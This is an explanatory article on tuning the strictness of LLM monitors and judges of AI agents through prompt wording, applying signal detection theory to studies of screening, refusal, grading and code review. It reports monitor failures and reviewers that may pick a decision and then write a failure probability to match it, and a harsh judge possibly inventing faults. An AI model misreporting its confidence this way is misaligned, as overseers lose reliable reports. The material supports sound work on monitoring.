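# Setting the strictness of LLM monitors through prompt wording

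## Thresholds, error rates and what an instruction can change

In AI safety, a monitor is an AI system that reads what another AI system has done, or is about to do, and decides whether to flag it. The monitored system is usually an agent, a model that acts by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A flag may block the action or pass it to a person for review. Many monitors are large language models (LLMs) working from a written prompt. They are a kind of LLM judge, a language model that assesses a text, an action or a transcript against stated criteria. LLM judges also moderate content, review code and grade other models' answers.

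Any monitor will miss some bad actions and flag some harmless ones, and which mistake is worse depends on where it runs. The operator of an agent with access to a bank's production database will tolerate many false alarms. False alarms are the bigger worry if programmers switch the monitor off whenever it interrupts them too often. Operators therefore want a way to set how strict a monitor is. An ordinary classifier has a numeric threshold for this. With an LLM judge, the obvious approach is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "flag only clear violations" or "when in doubt, flag". To find out whether such an instruction can replace a threshold, we first need to specify what a threshold does.

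### The number in an ordinary classifier

A classifier gives each case a score, such as an estimated probability that an action is harmful. The code flags every case that scores above a threshold and lets the rest through. A flagged case is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. A case that gets through is a false negative if it is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless.

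Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a glaucoma test that measures eye pressure. In their hypothetical figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. Any other cut-off between 10 and 40 produces some mix of the same two errors, because a reading in that range can come from either kind of eye.

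Three ratios summarise the outcomes:

- Recall (R) is the share of bad cases that the classifier flags: true positives divided by all bad cases.
- The false-positive rate (F) is the share of harmless cases that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless cases.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact bad: true positives divided by all flags.

Recall and the false-positive rate together make up the operating point, and moving the threshold changes both in the same direction. Swets and colleagues give the example of breast screening. If doctors call a woman back whenever the estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the threshold at 2%, the figures might be 95 and 50. The lower threshold finds fifteen more cancers per hundred and costs thirty more false alarms per hundred healthy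 women, and all the while the reading of the images is exactly as good as it was. Which threshold is better depends on what the errors cost and on how common cancer is among the women screened. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In this literature a "strict" threshold is one that demands a lot of evidence, whereas a strict monitor, in ordinary speech, is one that flags a lot. A strict monitor therefore has a low threshold.)

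Precision differs from the other two ratios because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the classifier. If π is the share of bad cases in everything the classifier reads, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision at the two screening thresholds depends on how many of the women have cancer. If half had it, precision would be 80% at the higher threshold and 66% at the lower one. If one in ten had it, precision would fall to 31% and 17%. Precision measured on a test set where half the cases are bad is therefore little help in predicting precision in a deployment where almost none are.

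Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each value gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the corner where the classifier flags nothing and ends at the corner where it flags everything. A better classifier has a curve that bows further towards high recall and few false positives. The area under the curve, a common summary, is 0.5 for a classifier that cannot tell bad cases from harmless ones and 1 for a perfect one. Plotting precision against recall over the same thresholds gives the precision-recall curve. An operator with a fixed requirement, say precision of at least 95%, chooses a threshold from the part of this curve that meets it. *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) points out that each distinct score contributes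 at most one point to the curve, so a classifier with few distinct scores offers few settings to choose from.

A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has one recall and one false-positive rate, which give a single point on the ROC curve. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the general rule that a scale with r possible ratings yields r − 1 points, and a yes/no answer is a scale with two ratings. The judge's output does not separate close calls from obvious flags, and the operator cannot work out afterwards what a slightly lower threshold would have caught.

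The judge model computes a probability for the word "yes" before writing it, but many commercial services don't show customers these probabilities. An operator can also ask the judge to write out a score, though the scores tend to be coarse. Without probabilities or scores, the only way to get a second pair of error rates is to change the prompt and run the whole test set again.

### Telling strictness from skill

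Suppose an operator rewords a judge's prompt, and recall rises from 84% to 87% while the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 31%. Has the new wording lowered the judge's threshold, or has it made the judge worse?

Radiologists faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when it emerged that different doctors sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed people in the field until, as Stanislaw and Todorov recount, researchers discovered that part of the disagreement came from how much evidence each doctor required rather than how well each could see. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, separates these two factors. It assumes that a yes/no judge gives each case a hidden score. Scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve around one mean, and scores for bad cases follow a bell curve around a higher mean. The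 judge answers yes whenever the score passes a fixed point, called the criterion.

Two numbers then describe the judge. Write H for the hit rate, which is this literature's name for recall, and F for the false-positive rate, which it calls the false-alarm rate. Let z(p) be the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.159) = −1. Then

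d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge separates bad cases from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the means. At c = 0 the judge has no bias. A negative c means it is biased towards flagging cases, and a positive c means it is biased towards letting them pass.

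The table shows what two rewordings of the same prompt might do.

| Prompt | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.841 | 0.159 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Rewording A | 0.933 | 0.309 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Rewording B | 0.869 | 0.309 | 1.12 | −0.50 | 1.62 | −0.31 |

Rewording A moves only the criterion. The judge flags on less evidence, so it catches nine more bad cases in every hundred and raises fifteen more false alarms per hundred harmless cases. Rewording B adds exactly as many false alarms but catches only three more bad cases per hundred. The judge would produce the same results if it kept all its original flags and then flagged about 18% of the remaining cases at random. Both rewordings increase recall and the number of flags, so an operator who looked at either measure alone would think both prompts had worked. The fall in d′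 shows that rewording B made the judge worse at telling bad cases from harmless ones.

In human observers, instructions and payoffs mainly shift the decision threshold and leave sensitivity unchanged. Dusoir's 1975 review, *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, describes a 1961 experiment by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall in which four practised observers had to keep their false-alarm rates within prescribed bands, such as 0 to 7% or 21 to 28%, and learned their actual rate after every block of trials. Their average rates came within four percentage points of the targets with no loss of sensitivity (d′), although nearly all the deviations were on the low side.

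Whether LLM judges can be handled the same way is much less settled. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that their criterion can move while their skill stays about the same. The researchers had five models audit restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the customer review that exposed the error. The researchers varied how the recommending assistant appeared to describe its own checking, from no account to a long one with explicit claims of verification. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest. Over the same range, c went from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which on its own would have suggested that the models had become worse at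 telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

These results have two limitations. The models caught 99 to 100% of the planted errors in every condition, and a hit rate of exactly 1 has no finite z-score, so the d′ values depend on a standard statistical correction and are less exact than they look. Chen and colleagues also did not vary the auditors' instructions, though they suggest testing prompts that recalibrate the criterion next. They did establish that material an operator may not think of as a setting can shift the operating point a long way, and much further in some models than in others. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% in one open-weight model, but only from 22% to 30% in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

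A control that ought to move only the criterion may have other effects too. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested temperature, the setting that governs how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, on three small open-weight models answering factual questions. Raising the temperature is in theory like changing the payoffs in a human experiment, but it shifted the criterion and also changed the area under the ROC curve in every condition.

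The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but in Cacioli's results they were not. The ratio of their widths, which is the slope of the ROC curve when both axes are in z-units, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, whereas equal widths would give 1. With unequal widths, d′ changes as the criterion moves even if the judge's skill is constant. For example, if the slope for the original prompt in the table were 0.6, shifting only the criterion to bring F to 0.309 would bring H to 0.903, and d′ would fall to 1.8.

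In people, too, d′ can fall when an instruction shifts the threshold. In the study *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, airport screeners who were told to flag more readily had a lower d′. But their results fitted a single ROC curve with a slope of 0.6, and a measure that allowed for the unequal widths of the two distributions showed no significant change. A small fall in d′ between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the new wording made the judge worse at telling cases apart. A better test is to plot the whole curve from the same judge's ratings or scores on the same cases and check whether the new point lies on it. A judge that gives only yes/no answers cannot provide that curve or show whether the equal-width assumption holds.

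### What a change of wording can alter

Changing a threshold affects only how high a score must be to be flagged, not the scores themselves. A sentence in a prompt can have at least three different effects, often at once.

An instruction can change the definition of what counts as bad. "Flag any deletion of files" and "flag any deletion the user did not ask for" are different rules, and a judge that applied each of them perfectly would flag different actions. This is easy to mistake for a change in strictness. Suppose that of 1,000 actions the narrow rule covers 40 and the broad rule covers 100, including those 40. A flawless judge working under the broad rule flags all 100. If the operator scores it against labels written for the narrow rule, it appears to have perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 6.25% (60 of the 960 other actions), as though someone had lowered a threshold, even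 though it applied its own rule without error. A fair comparison of two definitions needs a set of labels for each, and is then more about policy than about error rates.

An instruction can change how much evidence the monitor requires before flagging. For example, "Flag only if you are nearly certain that the user did not ask for this" keeps the definition of what to flag but requires more certainty to apply it. Such an instruction is a verbalized threshold, the closest equivalent in words to a classifier's numeric threshold. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov report that the way a judge defines reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

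Changing the instructions can also make the judgment itself better or worse. A worked example may help the judge detect a pattern it had been missing, while a long list of rules may distract it from the purpose of the task. Beyazit and colleagues asked one open-weight model for probabilities under three prompts with increasingly specific instructions on how to do the task. The scores became finer, as intended, but the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.79 to 0.75 and then to 0.66. Changing the threshold could not make up for this, because the model's ranking of the cases had become worse.

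The effects of an instruction in a real prompt are hard to separate. "Be conservative" might lead a model to narrow its idea of a violation, require more proof, or attend to surface features that look risky. An operator adjusting the monitor's strictness intends only to change how much proof it requires.

### Four tests for a verbalized threshold

The comparison with a numerical threshold comes down to four questions.

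Raising a threshold can only lower recall and the false-positive rate or leave them unchanged, whereas asking for fewer false alarms in the prompt might leave the number of false alarms unchanged or even increase it. If false alarms fall and recall rises, the operator benefits, but the prompt has improved the judge rather than worked as a threshold.

Prompt wording is more useful for setting strictness if it can change error rates in small steps. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless actions gains little from two wordings that produce rates of 1% and 20%, unless a third produces a rate in between. How small the steps must be depends on the use. Beyazit and colleagues suggest that controlling precision in steps of 0.25 may be enough for sorting texts by sentiment but would not be for medical diagnosis.

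Rewordings A and B differ in whether the judge stays on the same curve. One can check this by comparing d′, plotting the points or looking at individual cases. Lowering a numerical threshold adds flags and removes none, so if a supposedly stricter prompt fails to flag many actions that the old prompt flagged, something other than the criterion has changed. On a test set with 100 bad cases, a measured recall of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so telling A from B with any confidence would take a few hundred bad cases.

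A monitor's strictness should stay the same when the operator reruns the prompt, rewords it, or moves to a newer model. Even a rerun can change the result. Chen and colleagues gave their auditors every prompt three times, and one open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, contradicted itself in about 17% of the conditions, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a numerical threshold, the same score always leads to the same decision, so any variation comes from the scoring. With a verbalized threshold, the model interprets the threshold and judges the case in a single pass, so a paraphrase can change both.

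## Asking a classifier to favour precision or recall

The simplest verbalized threshold is a sentence telling the judge which of its two kinds of mistake is worse. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, tested this kind of instruction on two datasets. For CoLA, the model judged whether sentences from linguistics publications were grammatically acceptable. For CliniFact, it judged whether a research abstract supported a claim from a clinical trial. The judges were Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Both are far weaker than the models an operator could use as a monitor today.

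Each model classified every case under three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the question. The precision version added that wrongly guessing the positive class ("acceptable" or "true") had worse consequences than wrongly guessing the negative class, and the recall version swapped the two classes. Neither version quantified the difference in consequences. Yoon and colleagues reported the precision, recall and accuracy below. The last three columns are a reanalysis of their figures.

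| Dataset and model | Wording | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 0.914 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.19 | 2.05 | −0.13 |
| | Precision | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.20 | 2.08 | −0.19 |
| | Recall | 0.869 | 0.929 | 0.854 | 0.31 | 1.95 | −0.49 |
| CoLA, Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 0.868 | 0.547 | 0.634 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
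| | Precision | 0.759 | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| | Recall | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.619 | 0.49 | 0.45 | −0.19 |
| CliniFact, GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 0.660 | 0.747 | 0.832 | 0.14 | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| | Precision | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.835 | 0.13 | 1.76 | 0.25 |
| | Recall | 0.660 | 0.747 | 0.832 | 0.14 | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| CliniFact, Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 0.338 | 0.976 | 0.491 | 0.68 | 1.50 | −1.23 |
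| | Precision | 0.312 | 0.928 | 0.443 | 0.73 | 0.85 | −1.04 |
| | Recall | 0.324 | 0.976 | 0.459 | 0.73 | 1.38 | −1.29 |

With the precision wording, precision fell in three of the four pairings and rose by one percentage point in the fourth, a net change of only three answers out of 316. The recall wording raised recall for both models on CoLA but for neither on CliniFact.

### Did the sentence move the threshold?

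Precision and recall alone cannot show whether the recall wording worked as a threshold on CoLA. That takes the false-positive rate, which depends on the share of positive cases, π. Yoon and colleagues give neither number, but their accuracy figures are enough to recover both. A classifier's errors are the positives it misses, π(1 − R), plus its false positives, πR(1/P − 1), where P is precision and R is recall. Setting the sum equal to one minus the accuracy and solving for π gives

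π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

For GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt on CoLA, the implied share of acceptable sentences is 0.142 / 0.206, or about 0.69. A test set with 365 acceptable sentences out of 527 reproduces all of GPT-4o-mini's figures exactly. Llama's figures imply a share of 0.68 or 0.69, so its d′ and c are slightly less exact. The same calculation for CliniFact gives 83 true claims out of 316.

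With GPT-4o-mini on CoLA, the recall wording acted like a lower threshold. The criterion fell from −0.13 to −0.49, while d′ stayed near 2, and its small drop was within the sampling error of about 0.14. The model accepted 19 more acceptable sentences and 21 more unacceptable ones. Randomly switching enough "no" answers to "yes" to reach the same false-positive rate would have gained only about seven acceptable sentences.

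Llama got worse at the task. Under the precision wording it accepted fewer of the acceptable sentences and more of the unacceptable ones, which no movement along an ROC curve can produce. The recall wording raised recall from 55% to 66%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 19% to 49%, and random switching would have reached 71% recall at that false-positive rate. Yoon and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The model may be too small to compare two hypothetical mistakes and adjust its answer accordingly, as the sentence requires, especially since the CoLA prompt told it not to explain its reasoning.

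### Ranking the cases by tournament

Yoon and colleagues proposed a different way to get an adjustable threshold from a model that only produces text. They showed the model two cases at a time and asked which was more likely to belong to the positive class. The winners and losers then exchanged points under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every case starts at about 1,000 points. If cases A and B have ratings a and b, the expected chance that A wins is

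1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and that expectation. A win over an equally rated case is worth 16 points. A case that loses to one rated 400 points lower drops by 29. After enough rounds, the ratings put the whole dataset in order, and the operator can set a cut-off anywhere in it.

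Pairing the cases at random worked about as well as more complex schedules, such as the "Swiss" system from chess, which matches cases with similar ratings. On CoLA, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.83 for Llama; on CliniFact, it was 0.88 and 0.85. At the best cut-off, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was higher than with the plain prompt for both models on both datasets. On CoLA, it rose from 0.67 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.90 to 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini.

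The F1 gains overstate the method's benefit, because Yoon and colleagues chose the best round and the best cut-off on the same cases they were scoring. F1 is also a poor measure on CoLA, where answering "acceptable" every time would score 0.82. Converting the areas to d′ gives a fairer comparison. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the area equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion. The tournaments then imply a d′ of 2.07 for GPT-4o-mini on CoLA, and 1.68 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.48 for Llama on CliniFact, all close to the plain-prompt values in the table. Only Llama on CoLA did clearly better than with the plain prompt, at 1.36 against 1.01.

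In three of the four pairings, the tournament barely changed the model's skill and made the threshold adjustable. The adjustable threshold mattered most for Llama on CliniFact. With the plain prompt, Llama called 240 of the 316 claims true when only 83 were. An operator would use the precision wording in this situation, but it increased the number of claims called true to 247. Choosing a cut-off on the tournament ranking raised accuracy from 49% to 82%.

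A tournament takes a lot of computation. One round takes about as much as classifying every case once, and the curves levelled off only after 10 to 20 rounds. A tournament also ranks a fixed batch, so a monitor that has to decide on one new action at a time would need to compare each one with cases it had already ranked. Yoon and colleagues did not try this.

### Inclusive and strict prompts for screening abstracts

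Medical researchers have tested this kind of instruction more thoroughly, because systematic reviews pose a similar problem to monitoring. Reviewers must pick out the few relevant papers from thousands of database search results by their titles and abstracts. They usually never return to a paper they wrongly discard, so that mistake is worse than wrongly including one, which adds a few minutes of reading.

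Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, wrote prompts with five levels of bias towards inclusion (none, mild, moderate, heavy and extreme). They tested them on six models and 800 records from 23 medical reviews. Stronger wording led the models to include more records, as intended, and precision tended to fall as recall rose (correlation −0.47). The level with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of irrelevant records correctly excluded, varied by model. It was "none" for Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5, "heavy" for Gemini 1.5 Pro and "extreme" for GPT-4o.

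The effect of such an instruction can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Joos, Keim and Fischer, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to screen 8,323 papers, of which 88 were relevant. The original prompt told the model to discard a paper when unsure. After finding that the model had discarded 16 relevant papers, the researchers wrote seven alternative prompts. The counts below are from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them.

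| Prompt | Relevant papers kept (of 88) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 8,235) | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: discard when unsure | 72 | 98 | 1.2% | 3.17 | 0.68 |
| 1. Include when unsure | 80 | 176 | 2.1% | 3.36 | 0.35 |
| 2. As 1, adding that missed papers are the worse error | 82 | 215 | 2.6% | 3.43 | 0.23 |
| 3. No detailed criteria; discard only if certain | 87 | 1,690 | 20.5% | 3.10 | −0.73 |
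| 4. As 3, with the explanation from 2 | 87 | 1,688 | 20.5% | 3.10 | −0.73 |
| 5. As 4, asking for a balance with workload | 87 | 1,789 | 21.7% | 3.06 | −0.75 |
| 6. GPT-5's rewrite of the original; discard when unsure | 81 | 475 | 5.8% | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| 7. As 6, but include when unsure | 88 | 3,956 | 48.0% | 2.58 | −1.24 |

(The d′ and c for prompt 7 include the standard correction for a recall of 100%.)

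Reversing the original prompt's rule for doubtful papers produced one of the cleanest threshold shifts yet achieved through wording. The criterion halved, d′ did not fall, and the model kept eight more relevant papers along with 78 more irrelevant ones. Adding the reason for the rule, that missed papers were worse than extra ones, moved the model a little further in the same direction. Yoon and colleagues tested this kind of added sentence, and it did no harm here.

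The same reversal raised the false-positive rate by 42 percentage points in GPT-5's rewrite, but by less than one point in the original prompt. An operator could not have predicted this difference from the instruction itself. The settings are also unevenly spaced. No prompt returns between 475 and 1,688 irrelevant papers, so a reviewer willing to read about 1,000 has no setting close to that number. Prompt 5 explicitly asked the model to limit the manual work, but it increased the number of irrelevant papers by about a hundred.

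With only 88 relevant papers, most of the differences in d′ are too small to interpret. Prompt 3 also removed the detailed criteria as well as demanding certainty before discarding, so the model may have been working with a broader definition of a relevant paper. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts on open-weight models and found that recall went up when the prompt gave less information about the review, and F1 went up when it included the selection criteria. An operator who judged prompts by recall alone would therefore prefer the vaguer ones.

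Joos and colleagues also favoured recall by running several models and keeping a paper if any of them classified it as relevant. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B together kept all 88 relevant papers and only 166 irrelevant ones, although they chose that trio for its results on these same papers. The quality of the models mattered a great deal, since three small models combined the same way kept 82 relevant papers and 426 irrelevant ones, which is worse than Llama 3.1 8B did alone with prompt 2.

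Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight newer models with seven older ones and found only a small improvement in screening. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, rose from 0.347 to 0.365. Results varied more between reviews than between models.

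### Evidence from current models

None of these screening studies measured d′ and c on frontier models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did so in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, but they studied a different decision, whether to refuse a user's request. They gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a mixture of safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

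Prompts that put refusal first gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and c was lower in all 13 models. For a model with a typical d′ of about 2.4, this shift raises the refusal rate from 73% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts that spelled out both the conditions and what to do in unclear cases. Average d′ barely changed, at 2.36 and 2.41.

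This is encouraging but indirect evidence that a monitor's strictness can be set in words. Models have had a lot of training on deciding whether to help someone, and reviewing another agent's actions may be different. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the precise estimates come from the ten open-weight models.

Telling a judge how common the bad cases are should shift its criterion too, since a suspicious sign is more likely to indicate a bad case where bad cases are frequent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons the higher figure moved the criterion, always towards answering "AI", and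 d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures, so the criterion did not move.

The size of the shift was the bigger problem. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds that a text is AI-written by 16, and an ideal judge's odds would change by the same factor. The base models' odds changed by factors of 1.2 to 4. Five of the six assistant models overreacted, by factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. For one of them, Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut the factor from about 42,000 to about 270. Most of these models were already poor at recognising AI text, and a judge that finds little evidence in the text may rely more on a number in the prompt. Even so, an operator who stated the true share of bad actions could not rely on getting the matching threshold.

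### Harsh and lenient judges

Another common approach is to give the judge a personality. In a small experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rate explanations from four models on nine criteria, using a five-point scale. The scores clustered near the top, so Overton added three lines telling the judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", respond as a harsh critic, and check at the end that it had done so.

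Ratings fell very unevenly. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for three of the four models and dropped to 4.99 for the fourth. Entailment, which concerns whether the conclusion follows, fell by less than 0.1. Coherence fell by 0.4 to 0.5 for three of the models and by 1.2 for gpt-oss-120b's own explanations, which went from roughly level with the others to clearly last. Merely raising the judge's standards would be unlikely to lower one model's score so much more than the others' on a single criterion. Overton interprets the wider spread of scores as a sign of sharper judgment. But there were no correct answers to compare the scores with, so the spread could equally come from the judge inventing faults, which the prompt warned against.

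Strictness also differs between models that receive identical instructions. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same judging prompt to two models grading answers to Swiss law exams: Qwen3-32B, which tended to be lenient, and DeepSeek-V3, which tended to be strict. Each judge's feedback was then used to improve the instructions for the models writing the answers. Instructions developed with the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores by 3.5 to 12.1 points out of 100, while those developed with the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by only 1.0 to 5.8.

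Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each judge gave. The strict judge's complaints led to narrow prohibitions tied to particular exam questions, while the lenient judge's comments led to general advice on structuring an answer. The baseline scores are more useful for setting a monitor's strictness. DeepSeek-V3 marked every model's answers lower than Qwen3-32B did, but the gap ranged from 1.3 to 6.4 points depending on which model wrote the answers, so no fixed correction would make the two judges equally strict.

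## Telling a reviewer what errors cost or how sure to be

Yoon and colleagues added sentences to their prompts telling the judge which mistake was worse, but not by how much. An operator who can put a number on how bad each mistake is can be more exact, because the two numbers imply a particular threshold. The judge is also easier to test, since we can calculate what it should have decided and compare that with what it did.

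### From costs to a threshold

Take a reviewer that reads a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) and either accepts or rejects it. Accepting a patch that fails costs C_FA, for "false accept". Rejecting a patch that works costs C_FR, for "false reject". Correct decisions cost nothing. If the patch has probability p of failing, accepting it costs p × C_FA on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

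(1 − p) × C_FR ≤ p × C_FA.

Solving for p gives the threshold τ:

p ≥ τ = C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

τ depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false accept to the harm from a false reject. If the two are equal, τ is 0.50, and the reviewer should reject any patch that is more likely than not to fail. If a false accept is ten times as harmful as a false reject, τ drops to 1/11, or about 0.09.

The costs affect τ but not p. If a company decides that failures are very expensive, a patch with a 20% chance of failing is no more likely to fail, though the company should now reject it. New evidence about the patch, or about how often patches fail in general, can change p.

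### Four code reviewers under two cost policies

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether LLM reviewers keep the two quantities separate. For each of 360 issues (reported bugs and requests) from Python projects, they chose one AI-written patch that had passed an automated test suite and one that had failed it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5 (running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex) reviewed these 720 patches. The study collected 15,792 responses.

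In the main comparison, a reviewer saw the issue, the patch, the surrounding code and a second model's one-word verdict on the patch, WARNING or CLEAR. It had to give a failure probability and decide whether to accept or reject the patch. One version of the prompt set the cost of either mistake at 1 and told the reviewer to reject at a probability of 0.5 or more. The other version changed only two lines, raising the cost of a false accept to 10 and lowering the stated threshold to about 0.091. The reviewers therefore didn't have to calculate the threshold, and neither change was a reason to give a different probability.

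The probabilities changed anyway. The table gives the average change, in which rises and falls offset each other, and the average size of the change regardless of direction. The average change comes from 160 matched comparisons per reviewer, and the other columns come from the 200 issues in the test set. The losses are per issue under the 10:1 costs.

| Reviewer | Average change (points) | Average movement (points) | Loss: reviewer's own decisions | Loss: code applies τ to the 10:1 probabilities | Loss: code applies τ to the equal-cost probabilities |
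|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −6.8 | 14.8 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.1 | 13.6 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −7.9 | 16.9 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | −9.6 | 15.3 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Part of the movement in the probabilities is ordinary variation between reruns, which Kudum and colleagues estimated from 40 repeated cases per reviewer. Changing the policy moved the probabilities 4 to 7 points more than a rerun did for Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek the extra movement was 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

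Three of the four reviewers lowered their risk estimates when the prompt gave failures more weight. This is surprising, because a reviewer that confused the severity of a failure with its probability would be expected to raise them. Lower estimates defeat the purpose of the lower threshold. Suppose a reviewer gives a patch a 14% chance of failing and accepts it when both kinds of error are equally bad. At 10:1 the threshold is 9.1%, so the reviewer should reject the same patch. But if the new prompt also lowers the estimate to 8%, the reviewer still accepts it. With a threshold so close to zero, a shift of a few percentage points can reverse many decisions.

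If the probability is unstable, an operator also can't reuse stored scores when the penalties for errors change, and a correction learned from scores under one policy may be wrong under another.

All four reviewers did worse than a reviewer that rejects everything, which would have a loss of exactly 1 per issue because each issue has one working patch and one failing one. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, depending on how many working ones it accepted. To beat blanket rejection at these costs, a reviewer has to accept more than ten working patches for every failing one.

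The reviewers mostly followed the threshold. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 made the decision it implied for their stated probability in 98%, 88% and 97% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 74%. Having code apply the threshold to those probabilities reduced the losses only slightly. Losses fell much more when the code used the probabilities the reviewers had given for the same patches under equal costs. Even then, the losses were no lower than 1, and the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches.

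A reviewer may first settle on a decision and then write a number to match. Under equal costs, any number below 0.5 is consistent with accepting a patch. At 10:1 the number must be below 0.091, so a reviewer that still accepts the patch may have to write a lower number. Mistral's answers fit this explanation in a different way. When the second model's verdict was CLEAR, Mistral gave the printed threshold itself as the failure probability in 37 of 80 cases, and rejected the patch each time. It never gave that number in the 80 matching equal-cost cases. But it may have just copied the number, and Kudum and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They also changed the cost and the printed threshold together, so either change could be responsible.

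The reviewers did respond to information that should change the probability. When Kudum and colleagues lowered the stated share of failing patches from 50% to 10% and kept the costs equal, the average estimate fell by 9 to 24 points.

### Taking the costs out of the prompt

Kudum and colleagues also built a modular version, which separates estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it:

1. The reviewer reads the issue, the patch and the surrounding code and gives only a failure probability. The prompt contains no costs, threshold or request for a decision.
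2. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acts as a monitor and gives its own failure score.
3. Code combines the two numbers into one probability.
4. Code compares that probability with τ and accepts or rejects the patch.

If r is the reviewer's probability and m is the second model's score, the combined probability is

σ(β₀ + β_R logit(r) + β_M logit(m)),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and σ is the reverse function, which turns the sum back into a probability. Kudum and colleagues chose the three β values on 160 separate issues from other projects. The values set how much each model counts and correct for any habit of giving numbers that are too high or too low.

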